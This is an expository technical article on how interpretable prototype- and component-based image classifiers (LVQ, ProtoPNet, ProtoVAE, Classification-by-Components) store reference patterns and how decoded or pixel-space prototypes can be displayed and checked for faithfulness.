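# Visualising prototypes and parts in interpretable image classifiers

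## What there is to show: prototypes, components and the choice of method

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or 200 species of bird. The most accurate ones are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, so it is hard to work out why an image got a given answer. One family of classifiers is designed to avoid this problem. Each classifier learns a set of reference examples during training, then classifies a new image by measuring how similar it is to each of them. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, place the idea in the tradition of case-based reasoning, which uses known solutions to old problems to solve similar new ones, much as an ornithologist compares a bird's markings with those of known species.

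Prototype classifiers are attractive because, if a classifier decides by similarity to stored examples, a person who looks at those examples sees the grounds for the decision. Explaining an ordinary network after training takes a separate modelling effort, and *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision, none of them correct. Whether a person can look at the stored examples depends on the form in which the classifier stores them.

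### Prototypes stored as pixels

The oldest of these classifiers use learning vector quantisation (LVQ), a family of algorithms that goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen in the late 1980s. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) traces its later variants. A prototype is a learned reference example, usually tied to one class. In LVQ, each prototype is itself an image, stored as a list of numbers as long as the input, so for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels it has 784 values. The classifier computes the distance from a new image to every prototype and returns the class of the nearest one.

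For each labelled training example, the algorithm moves the nearest prototype a little towards the example if the prototype belongs to the right class, and away from it otherwise. A later version, generalised LVQ (GLVQ), replaces this rule of thumb with a quantity to minimise, based on (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. This fraction lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier gets the example right.

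Such a prototype can be shown without any visualisation method, by arranging its 784 numbers in 28 rows and displaying them as shades of grey. Models of this kind are called shallow because no deep network comes before the comparison. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) counts them as interpretable because their prototypes can be shown this way and because a person can follow the distance formula and the nearest-wins rule. However, the basic training rule doesn't keep a prototype's values between black and white, and *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) warns that prototypes outside that range may not be interpretable. Keeping the values within the range reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

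Shallow prototypes classify poorly. In the same 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, GLVQ reached 83% with one prototype per class and 95% with 128 per class, while a small convolutional network (the standard kind of neural network for images) reached 99%. Distance between pixel arrays is a bad measure of likeness. If a thin handwritten 1 is moved a few pixels to the side, its ink no longer overlaps with the original, so the two copies can be further apart in pixel distance than a 1 and a 7 whose stems overlap. The measure is worse on colour photographs, where lighting, pose and background all change the pixel values.

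### The image collections

Size is the other difficulty, and it differs greatly between the collections on which researchers test these classifiers.

| Collection | Contents | Usual input | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing, 10 classes | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
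| SVHN | house numbers photographed from the street, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| CUB-200-2011 | photographs of birds, 200 species | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 |
| ImageNet | photographs of all kinds, usually 1,000 classes | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 |

A colour image has three values per pixel, so the counts rise faster than the pixel dimensions suggest. MNIST is also unusually tidy, with digits centred on a plain background. An LVQ model for ImageNet with one prototype per class would need about 150 million numbers (1,000 × 150,528). ResNet-50, a widely used deep network, has 26 million parameters and is far more accurate.

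### From image to class

The remedy is to pass each image through an encoder before the comparison. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) or a grid of vectors. The space of these vectors is called the latent space, and the classifier measures similarity there instead of between pixels. The encoder is trained together with the rest of the classifier, or beforehand on the same task, so images of one class can end up close together in latent space even when their pixels are very different. The network of Li and colleagues compresses the 784 values of an MNIST digit to 40, compares them with 15 learned prototypes of the same length, and classifies 99.22% of test digits correctly, about as accurate as comparable networks without prototypes.

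Adding an encoder can raise accuracy without adding prototypes. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) put a small encoder in front of GLVQ and kept one prototype per class. Accuracy on MNIST was 97.8%, about 15 points higher than the shallow version with the same number of prototypes. On CIFAR-10 it was 79.2%, about the same as an ordinary output layer on the same encoder.

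*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a "prototypical part network" built to tell bird species apart. Most later designs follow its pattern. The encoder turns a photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A latent patch is one cell or a small block of cells. ProtoPNet has 10 prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as the one in a cell.

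For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and converts it to a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the prototype and cell vectors are identical. These scores form a 7 by 7 grid, the prototype's activation map. The network passes on only the largest score, which measures how strongly the prototype is present in the image, regardless of location.

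In the woodpecker example, one prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker matched best at the bird's head, with a score of 6.499, and another at the wing, with 4.392. Because the formula is logarithmic, these scores mean very close matches. Solving it for d² gives at most about 0.0015 for the head and 0.013 for the wing. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total, which in this example is correct. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species, and a last stage pushes the negative weights towards zero. Across six encoders, Chen and colleagues found that this method was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same encoder without prototypes, and with two of the encoders it was more accurate.

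It is tempting to equate each of the 49 cells with a square of the photograph 32 pixels wide, since 224 divided by 7 is 32. The cell does sit at that position, but a much larger area can affect its value. The region of input pixels that can influence one latent patch is its receptive field, and it widens with every layer, because each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the one before. Two layers may give a receptive field of only 7 by 7 pixels. For VGG-16, one of the encoders in ProtoPNet, adding up the thirteen convolutional and five pooling layers gives 212 by 212, nearly the whole photograph. (In the LVQ literature, Nova and Estévez included, "receptive field" has an unrelated meaning: the set of inputs for which a given prototype is the nearest.)

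### Prototypes and components, wholes and parts

Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, which each belong to one species, a component is a learned reference pattern that belongs to no class. Its absence can count as evidence as well as its presence. *Classification-by-Components*, by Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, took the idea from a theory in cognitive psychology that people recognise objects by their generic parts. For the digit 1, a vertical bar should be present and curved strokes should be absent, while a serif or a bottom stroke does not matter because only some people write them. For each pair of class and component, the model has probabilities that the component must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant, and the three add up to one.

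One of their experiments shows how the roles differ. With ten components for the ten digits, the model nearly always settled into the prototype scheme by itself, with one component per digit. When the researchers allowed it only nine, every digit except the 1 kept its own component. The model recognised the 1 mostly by its lack of resemblance to the component that looked like an 8, because an 8 is all curves and has the most white pixels of any digit, while a 1 has the fewest. A person who saw a picture of that component without knowing that it counts against the class would draw the wrong conclusion about how the model recognises a 1.

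Sharing reference patterns also reduces how many a model needs. ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species, while a component model in the 2024 paper by Saralajew and colleagues uses 768 for the same species. Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Li and colleagues already complained that "prototype" is overloaded, since in some branches of machine learning it means an average of several encoded examples, which isn't expected to resemble an image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, applies the word to parts as well as whole objects, including parts that several classes share.

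Prototypes and components can each stand for a whole image or for a piece of one. In the digit network of Li and colleagues, a prototype is a complete digit. ProtoPNet's prototypes are patch-sized because, as Rudin and colleagues explain, comparing whole images makes little sense when one aspect of an image resembles one known case and another aspect resembles a different one, as with a building that mixes two architectural styles. With patches, a picture of the prototype also has to show which part of an image the vector stands for.

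### Three ways to get a picture

The trained ProtoPNet therefore holds 2,000 lists of a few hundred numbers each. People can't read meaning from these lists, so showing them one, or a score of 6.499 against it, explains nothing. Designers can't run the encoder backwards to recover an image, because it discards information. Many different images may share nearly the same vector, and a vector that training has moved freely in latent space may not correspond to any image. Designers need a further step to produce the picture, and they have three methods to choose from.

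Researchers can show a prototype or component in three ways. They can decode its latent vector using a second network, the decoder, trained to turn latent vectors back into images. The picture may be blurred or unrealistic where the decoder is not good enough. They can instead learn the prototype or component as pixels and pass it through the same encoder as the input. Training must then adjust the pixel values through the whole encoder, and may produce a pattern that works for the encoder but that a person cannot recognise. Or they can crop a training photograph, which requires replacing each learned prototype with the nearest latent patch of a real training image (a step called projection). The crop is sharp, but it may contain more than the prototype responds to, or show the wrong region altogether.

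This choice affects the model as well as its display. Li and colleagues train the decoder jointly with the classifier and add two terms to the training objective that keep prototypes near real encoded images, so that they decode to something sensible. Khan and colleagues start each prototype as a randomly drawn training image and adjust its pixels with the encoder frozen. In ProtoPNet, projection overwrites the prototype vectors, and Chen and colleagues' proof that this leaves predictions unchanged holds only under certain conditions, chiefly that the prototypes do not move far. For a finished classifier with free latent prototypes, all three methods may require more training.

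### Faithful and understandable

A picture of a prototype can fail by being unfaithful or by being hard to understand. It is faithful if it shows what the model actually used, whether or not it looks plausible. It is understandable if it gives viewers a correct idea of what the prototype stands for. The list of latent numbers is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand it. A sharp photograph of a woodpecker's head is easy to recognise, but it would be unfaithful if the score had come from the branch behind the head.

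Claims about these models often conflate the computation with the picture used to explain it. Li and colleagues describe their explanations as loyal to what the network computes. This is true by construction for the distances and weights, because the network computes the class from them alone. But the classification does not use the picture, whether it is a decoder's output or a rectangle cut from a training photograph, so whether the picture is also faithful to the computation needs to be checked separately.

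Saralajew and colleagues go further in the 2024 paper and call it misleading to describe the deep versions as interpretable at all. They object that the encoder remains a black box, so even good pictures of both patches don't show why it places them close together or far apart. They argue that such a model is at best partially interpretable, because it gives insight into the last step if that step is well designed. That step can be poorly designed, as they found in PIP-Net, a later part-based classifier that mistook a fish crow for a raven. The component most similar to the image correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar component, a hooked beak, had a larger weight and contributed more to the prediction. Better pictures would not have revealed this error without the weights.

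The objection seems right about the encoder, but the pictures can still be useful. A doctor or an ornithologist may not need to know how an encoder computes similarity to notice that a prototype consists of background. For that, the picture has to be both faithful and understandable, and a method can easily achieve one without the other. Khan and colleagues, for example, mark their GLVQ models as interpretable because the prototypes stay in pixel space. This guarantees an image to display, but not that anyone will recognise what is in it.

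## Decoding a prototype into an image

The digit network of Li and colleagues, whose decoder and classifier learn together, is small enough to follow from one end to the other.

### From pixels to a class and back

The encoder and the decoder form an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained so that the output of the second resembles the input of the first. The encoder has four convolutional layers, each of which halves the width and height of its input (rounding up). An image of 28 × 28 pixels shrinks to 14 × 14, 7 × 7, 4 × 4 and finally 2 × 2 cells with 10 numbers in each. Laid end to end, these make a code of 40 numbers. The decoder runs through four similar layers in the opposite direction. Classification takes four steps:

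1. The encoder f turns the image x into its code, z = f(x).
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from the code to each of the 15 prototypes, by adding up the squared differences over all 40 numbers.
3. A linear layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the 15 distances.
4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

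If each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 to its own class and 0 to every other class, the classifier applies the nearest-prototype rule of LVQ in latent space. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, because a designer rarely knows how many prototypes a class needs. Prototypes are therefore not assigned to classes in advance, and each one's role has to be inferred from the learned weights.

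The decoder turns a prototype into an image after its 40 numbers are arranged back into a 2 × 2 grid. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) explains that this works because the prototype represents a complete image and has the same shape as an image's code. A ProtoPNet vector fills only one of 49 cells, so a decoder for whole images would have no values for the other 48.

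### What each term of the loss does for the picture

Training minimises a sum of four terms, E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂. On the digits, all three λ weights are 0.05.

E is the classification error, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). It does nothing for the picture. R is the reconstruction error:

R = average over training images xᵢ of ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

where g is the decoder. This term teaches the decoder to draw, but only from the codes of real images. Nothing in R controls what comes out when the input is a vector far from all of those codes, and a prototype that training moves freely may well be such a vector. The other two terms deal with this:

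R₁ = average over prototypes pⱼ of the smallest ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖² over all training images

R₂ = average over training images xᵢ of the smallest ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖² over all prototypes

R₁ pulls every prototype towards the nearest encoded image. Because the decoder is continuous, two vectors that are close enough decode to similar pictures, though continuity alone doesn't determine how close they must be. A prototype near the code of a real 6 should therefore decode to something like that 6. R₂ pulls every encoded image towards its nearest prototype, so the codes cluster around the prototypes and the prototypes have to spread out to cover them all.

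R₂ can't replace R₁, although their formulas look alike. A prototype that is not the nearest one to any image contributes nothing to R₂, so R₂ does not pull it toward the images. The linear layer still uses its distance, so the prototype could influence every prediction while lying in a part of the latent space where the decoder has never had to produce an image.

Computing R₁ exactly would require comparing each prototype with all 55,000 training digits at every step. Li and colleagues take the minimum over only the current batch of 250 randomly drawn images. The nearest image therefore changes from step to step, which probably leaves a prototype among several similar images instead of on top of one. A low R₁ during training is also only an estimate, and finding the real distance requires computing it over the full training set afterwards.

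To test R₁ and R₂, Li and colleagues trained a model with 11 prototypes on computer-rendered colour images of cars, each 64 × 64 pixels. The classes were 11 viewing angles, 15 degrees apart. With all four terms, the prototypes decoded to recognisable cars. Without R₁, they no longer looked like real images, whether or not R₂ was present. When only R₂ was removed, they looked real, but some were near copies of one another and the set did not cover the data. These results are what we would expect from the formulas, though the researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not measure their quality. The full model classified 93.5% of the 154 test images correctly, one image fewer than a network without the interpretable parts (94.2%).

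### Reading the digit prototypes

Li and colleagues tested whether the interpretable parts reduce accuracy by comparing their network, which scored 99.22% on MNIST, with two reduced versions. Accuracy was 99.24% when they replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size, and 99.23% when they also removed the decoder. These differences are two digits and one digit out of 10,000 test digits, so the prototypes and decoder did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

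The average reconstruction error was 4.22 per image. This is a sum of squared errors over 784 pixels, so the mean squared error per pixel is 4.22/784 = 0.0054. Its square root, about 0.07, is the typical error on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is good, but it slightly overstates the decoder's accuracy because most of a digit image is empty background, which is easy to reproduce. If all the error fell on a fifth of the pixels, the typical error there would be 0.16. Li and colleagues measured the error on training images and conclude from it that the decoder can map the prototypes faithfully to pixels. That conclusion also depends on R₁, because the prototypes are not themselves codes of images.

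The 15 decoded prototypes are sharp and mostly look like handwriting. There are three 6s that differ in the angle and the loop, two 3s with different curvature, three shapes like a 2, and one prototype for each of the other digits. What they do in the classifier depends on their weights to the ten classes. Each column below gives the weights of one prototype, for five of the fifteen:

| Class | Looks like a 0 | Looks like a 7 | Looks like a 6 (one of three) | Looks like a 2 (one of three) | Looks like a 2 (another) |
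|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25.66 | −1.22 | −5.52 | 1.71 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| 2 | −0.23 | 3.64 | 2.36 | −13.31 | −2.69 |
| 3 | 6.16 | 4.04 | 1.48 | −0.69 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.82 | 0.16 | −0.38 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 2.44 | −11.12 | 1.72 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1.56 | −22.36 | 2.41 | 1.59 | −4.82 |
| 8 | 3.98 | 4.04 | 1.43 | 3.18 | −4.14 |
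| 9 | −1.77 | 1.78 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 4.95 |

The layer multiplies distances rather than similarities, so a large negative weight means that the class loses a lot of score when the image is far from the prototype. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0. An image of a 4 is far from this prototype, which all but rules out the class 0, while an image of a 0 is close to it and the class loses little. The network thus classifies mostly by elimination, because every wrong class loses score from the image's distance to some prototype, which leaves the right class with the highest score.

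The weights are also larger in magnitude for digits with a single prototype. Those digits have weights between −17 and −26 to their prototype, while each of the three prototypes for 6 has a weight of about −11 to that class, because all three contribute to its score.

In the last column, the decoded picture looks like a 2, but its weight for the class 2 is only −2.69, against −4.82 for the 7 and −4.14 for the 8. Li and colleagues treat it as a prototype shared by the three classes, because the figure looks like a 7 if the tail is hidden and like an 8 if two of its ends are joined. That may be right, but a viewer without the weights would assign the prototype to 2, the class to which it matters least of the three. The viewer would also miss that closeness to this prototype is mainly evidence against a 9, the class for which it has its strongest positive weight, 4.95.

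A decoded prototype needs to be shown with its weights and, when explaining a single prediction, with the distances between the input and the prototypes. In an example from Li and colleagues, a test image of a 6 is closest to the three 6 prototypes, with one clearly closer than the other two, and the network classifies the image as a 6 with a probability of 99.99%.

### Stripes, collars and the colour of cars

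The same network trained on Fashion-MNIST classified 89.95% of the test images correctly, within the range of 87.6 to 92.5% for ordinary networks of similar complexity. Every class got at least one prototype, but the decoded garments had lost their stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned to treat the outline as the important information. They interpret the decoded cars in the same way, since all 11 had the same average colour and colour does not help determine the angle of view.

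The squared error is another possible cause. Kalinin (2026) derives in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences* that, for a given encoder, the decoder that minimises squared error outputs at each latent point the probability-weighted average of the images that could have produced that point. If striped and plain shirts share a region of latent space, and the stripes sit at different heights, the average is a smooth grey shirt. Drawing the stripes at any one height would give a larger squared error on average than leaving them out, so their absence does not mean that they are unimportant.

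The two explanations overlap, because images share a code exactly when the encoder has discarded what distinguishes them. If the code doesn't contain the stripes, the classifier can't use them, and a plain shirt is a faithful picture. But the code may well contain them and the decoder may be too weak to draw them, or the prototype may lie between the codes of differently striped shirts. The classifier could then be using information that the picture lacks. Passing a striped shirt or a red car through the autoencoder is a simple test. If the car comes out red, the code does contain colour, and the prototypes have an average colour because of where they lie among the codes.

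The code cannot be expected to hold everything, because reconstruction and classification need different information. *AutoProtoNet* (Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, 2022) added a decoder to a classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. On one set of small colour photographs, accuracy barely changed with the decoder, going from 80.31% to 80.16%. The encoder of an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images reached 46.08%, where guessing gives 20%. A code that is good for reconstruction can be poor for classification, so a joint loss has to balance the two.

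### Prototypes in a variational autoencoder

R₁ moves the prototypes into the region where the decoder works. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) is also designed to widen that region, by building the classifier on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder gives each image a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single code. The network then draws a random vector z from the Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with that mean and spread, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from z.

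ProtoVAE also compares z with the prototypes, using ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity score, and a linear layer turns these similarities into class scores. On MNIST it has five prototypes for each digit, each a vector of 256 numbers. Its accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST and 91.9% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly above a plain classifier with the same encoder.

The loss has three parts: the classification error, a VAE term and an orthonormality term. For one image, the VAE term is

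‖x − x̂‖² + Σⱼ wⱼ · KL( N(μ, σ) ‖ N(φⱼ, I) )

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the sum runs over the prototypes φⱼ of the image's own class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. An ordinary VAE draws the codes of all images towards one Gaussian around the origin. That would crowd the classes together, so Gautam and colleagues place a Gaussian with a spread of 1 around every prototype. The weight wⱼ is the image's similarity to prototype j, as a share of its similarities to all prototypes of the class, so an image is drawn most strongly to the prototypes it already resembles. Written out, each divergence contains half the squared distance between μ and φⱼ, so this one term covers the ground of both R₁ and R₂. It brings images to prototypes and prototypes to images.

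On its own, it would also bring all the prototypes of a class to the same central point. To prevent this, the orthonormality term subtracts the class average from each prototype in a class and penalises the resulting vectors unless they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

Gautam and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on MNIST. Without orthonormality, the prototypes collapsed to the centre of their class, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, to 99.2%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the collapse. Without the divergence, the decoded prototypes were poor and accuracy dropped to 58.8%, with large differences between runs. With both terms removed, accuracy was 98.9%. Orthonormality is evidently harmful without the divergence, probably because it fixes the arrangement of the prototypes while nothing draws the images to them.

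The orthonormality term also separates the prototypes of a class less than its name suggests. Vectors with their average subtracted add up to zero, so they can't all be at right angles. The term is smallest when they are spread evenly around the class centre, with any two √2 (about 1.4) apart, however heavily the designer weights it. That is very little when the Gaussian around each prototype has a standard deviation of 1 along all 256 axes. Consistent with this, *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) reports that ProtoVAE's prototypes occupied a small region of latent space and that multiplying the term by 100 barely changed the pictures. *Pantypes* replaces the term with a penalty that falls as the volume spanned by the prototypes of a class grows. On MNIST, the decoded 1s then included strokes leaning to either side and a 1 with a horizontal base. The new penalty can also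 push surplus prototypes beyond the data, as it did with one of the 9s.

### Why the random draw helps the decoder

Gautam and colleagues justify using a VAE by saying it reconstructs unusual samples better than a plain autoencoder, citing *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020). That paper examines whether small changes to the input image alter the reconstruction. It doesn't cover latent vectors that no image produced, which is the case that matters for a prototype.

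Because a VAE draws z at random, its decoder receives a slightly different vector each time the same image is encoded, and has to return the same picture. It therefore learns to ignore small shifts in z, as Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) describe a VAE as an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input. They measured the effect on MNIST using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower distances are better.

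| Images decoded from | Plain autoencoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| codes of test images | 12.95 | 18.26 |
| random points from one broad Gaussian | 58.73 | 19.21 |
| random points from ten Gaussians fitted to the codes | 10.66 | 17.66 |

The plain autoencoder reconstructs real images better than the VAE, but it does much worse on points drawn from one broad Gaussian, many of which fall between the clusters of codes. The VAE does almost as well on those points as on real images. In the last row, the points follow the codes more closely, and the plain autoencoder is ahead again. A plain decoder is therefore adequate for prototypes, and gives sharper images, as long as a term like R₁ actually keeps them near the data. The noise in a VAE helps it decode prototypes that lie slightly away from the data, but it also blurs the images and doesn't help with prototypes far outside the range of the noise.

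Gautam and colleagues defend the blur as a faithful picture of the average of a subgroup within a class. This view has some merit, but the amount of blur also depends on the designer's settings. On QuickDraw, a dataset of small grey sketches, the prototypes became sharper when the researchers used 20 per class instead of 3, and when they gave reconstruction more weight in the loss. At the highest weight, whiskers were visible in the cat prototypes. Prototypes are blurrier for small colour photographs.

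### Three checks on a decoded prototype

The first check is to reconstruct images that the network has not trained on. Gautam and colleagues show such reconstructions for comparison with their prototypes, reasoning that a prototype can't come out better than an ordinary image does. It helps to look for particular details as well as compute the average error, since a missing collar changes few pixels. Any detail missing from the reconstructions will also be missing from the prototypes, so its absence there doesn't prove anything about the classifier.

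Comparing each decoded prototype with its nearest training images helps reveal decoding errors. Distance must be measured in the latent space the classifier uses. Gautam and colleagues show three neighbours per prototype, and in their MNIST example a decoded 4 with a long crossbar appears beside three 4s with long crossbars. The comparison has theoretical support, since according to *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2018), an optimal VAE decoder outputs a weighted average of training images, with the largest weights on the closest ones. The decoder has probably added any feature that appears in the picture but in none of the neighbours, and it has dropped any feature that all the neighbours share but the picture lacks.

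The distances to the neighbours matter as much as their appearance, because every prototype has a nearest image, however far away. A reasonable reference is the distance between a typical training image and its own nearest neighbour. Kjærsgaard and colleagues use a related rule, removing a prototype if it is not the most similar one for any training image. They identified the stray 9 this way, although the decoder had produced a picture for it too.

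The third check is to run the decoded image back through the encoder. If p is the prototype, compute f(g(p)) and measure its distance from p (with a VAE, take the mean μ as the encoder's output). Leeb and colleagues use this round trip to find "holes" in latent space, where the encoder does not map the decoded image back close to the original vector. An exact match is too much to expect. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that ordinary VAEs do not reliably map their own decoded images back to the vectors they came from, and that a coloured digit drifts when it is repeatedly encoded and decoded. They propose extra training to make the encoder and decoder consistent with each other. In a prototype classifier, this would have to be part of the original training, because changing the encoder later changes every distance the classifier uses.

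The raw distance therefore needs a baseline. One option is to decode and re-encode the codes of held-out images and measure how far they move. Another is the distance from p to the nearest other prototype. If the decoded image, once re-encoded, is closer to a different prototype than to p, it is the wrong image to show. It also helps to classify the decoded image and check whether its scores match those of p.

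A prototype can pass this last check even if its picture is misleading. If the encoder ignores stripes, for example, the decoder could draw a shirt with any stripes and the encoder would return the same vector. The round trip catches only errors in details to which the classifier is sensitive. The comparison with the training images may catch some of the others, but it would miss false stripes if the neighbours all happened to have stripes.

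### The classifier never sees the picture

Checks are necessary because the classifier doesn't use the decoded image. Replacing the decoder after training would leave every prediction unchanged. The decoder does influence the encoder during training, through the reconstruction error, but this doesn't ensure that any particular detail in the decoded image reflects something the classifier uses.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "can only be as good as the decoder" and suggest more powerful generative models as a remedy. These would reduce the blur but also add more detail of their own, and *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. It explains an already trained classifier without any of its training data, using FLUX, a large text-to-image generator. The classifier's features are first rotated to better separate their channels (the numbers in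 each cell). For each channel, *ProDG* then adjusts the numerical form of the text prompt until the generated images activate that channel strongly and the others weakly. The images are far sharper than those of a small decoder.

These images pass through the classifier, so the strong response is real. But the fur, lighting and surroundings come from a generator that learned them from other pictures. The search also starts from the class names and penalises moving far from them, so a viewer who recognises a tortoise may be seeing the effect of the prompt. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 against an older technique, which searches for an image that maximises a network's response and uses outside constraints to make it look natural. They argued that the result mixes what the network computes with the constraints. The same objection applies less strongly to a decoder trained on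 the classifier's own images, but it gets stronger as the decoder gets better at producing convincing images by itself.

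## Learning parts as pixels and drawing them back into an image

A classifier needs a decoder to display its reference patterns only if it stores them as latent vectors. The Classification-by-Components network (CBC) of Saralajew and colleagues stores each component as an array of pixel values, so the picture of a component consists of the same numbers the classifier uses. Showing how a component affects a decision is harder, because the same component can count for one class and against another.

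### One encoder for images and components

An input image x and a component κₖ pass through the same encoder f, with the same weights. The network then compares the two codes and computes a detection probability between 0 and 1:

dₖ(x) = d(f(x), f(κₖ))

The function d has to return 1 when the two codes are identical. One suitable choice is exp(−‖f(x) − f(κₖ)‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the codes move apart. Another, which Saralajew and colleagues used on the digits, is the cosine of the angle between the codes, with negative values replaced by 0. It is safer to read the result as a similarity score than as a probability, because nothing in the training ensures that a component with a value of 0.7 is present in 70% of such images.

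Training adjusts the encoder, the component pixels and the class rules together. The loss for one training image is

max(0, p_wrong − p_correct + 0.3)

where p_correct is the score of the correct class and p_wrong is the highest score of any other class. An image stops contributing once the correct class leads by 0.3. To update a component, the training algorithm works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the component's code, then the detection probability and finally the loss. It moves the pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, within the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

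Saralajew and colleagues started from random pixels and added no loss term to make the components look realistic, so any shapes in the finished components come from learning to classify. prosemble, an open-source library that implements the version with whole-image components, starts from randomly chosen training images instead and clips the pixel values to the valid range after every update. A component that began as a training image of a 5 and still looks like a 5 is little evidence of what training did, so it helps to keep the starting images for comparison.

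A component enters the network as an image, so no decoder can blur it or add detail. A whole-image component fed back in as an input would have a detection probability of exactly 1. Other images can match equally well if they have the same code or, with cosine similarity, a code that points in the same direction. The picture is therefore one example of what the component responds to. It does not show how much an image can differ from that example and still match, which depends on the encoder.

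Training takes a lot of computation because the encoder has to process all the components again at every step, and the number of pixel values to learn grows with the size of the image. After training, the designer can store the components' codes, so classifying an image takes about as long as with an ordinary network. The ImageNet version learned latent components instead of pixel ones, which made training much faster, but latent components can't be viewed directly as images.

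### Presence, absence and irrelevance

The researchers call the probability that a component must be present positive reasoning (r⁺), the probability that it must be absent negative reasoning (r⁻), and the probability that it is irrelevant indefinite reasoning (r⁰). For each class c and component k, r⁺ + r⁻ + r⁰ = 1, and the score of the class is

p_c(x) = Σₖ [dₖ(x)·r⁺ + (1 − dₖ(x))·r⁻] / Σₖ (1 − r⁰)

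The numerator adds up how well the image agrees with the requirements of the class, and the denominator adds up how much the components matter to it. Suppose that the class is the digit 1 and that there are three components:

| Component | Detection d | Positive r⁺ | Negative r⁻ | Indefinite r⁰ | d·r⁺ + (1 − d)·r⁻ | 1 − r⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
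| Curve | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Serif | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 1.575 | 1.7 |

The score is 1.575/1.7 = 0.93. Almost half of the numerator comes from the absence of a curve in the image. If the curve were present, with a detection value of 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would add only 0.08 to the numerator and the score would drop to 0.55. The serif's detection value does not affect the score.

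A CBC can give two classes a high score at the same time, or give all ten a low one, because its class scores do not have to add up to one as the outputs of a softmax do.

In ProtoPNet, a strong match with another species' prototype can lower the score through a negative weight, but the lack of a match adds nothing. With negative reasoning in a CBC, the absence of a component can add to the score. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because d·r⁺ + (1 − d)·r⁻ is the same as r⁻ + d·(r⁺ − r⁻). Each component has a weight, r⁺ − r⁻, which may be negative, and a constant, r⁻, which the class starts with and loses if the component is detected. Unlike an ordinary linear layer, a CBC must derive its constants and weights from probabilities, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.

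A thought experiment in the 2024 paper by Saralajew and colleagues shows why the absence of a feature should count. To put numbers on it, suppose that classes A and B share nine features and A also has a tenth. If only presence counts and each class's score is the fraction of its features that the image contains, an image of A scores 10/10 for A and 9/9 for B, so the classes tie. If B also requires the tenth feature to be absent, B scores 9/10.

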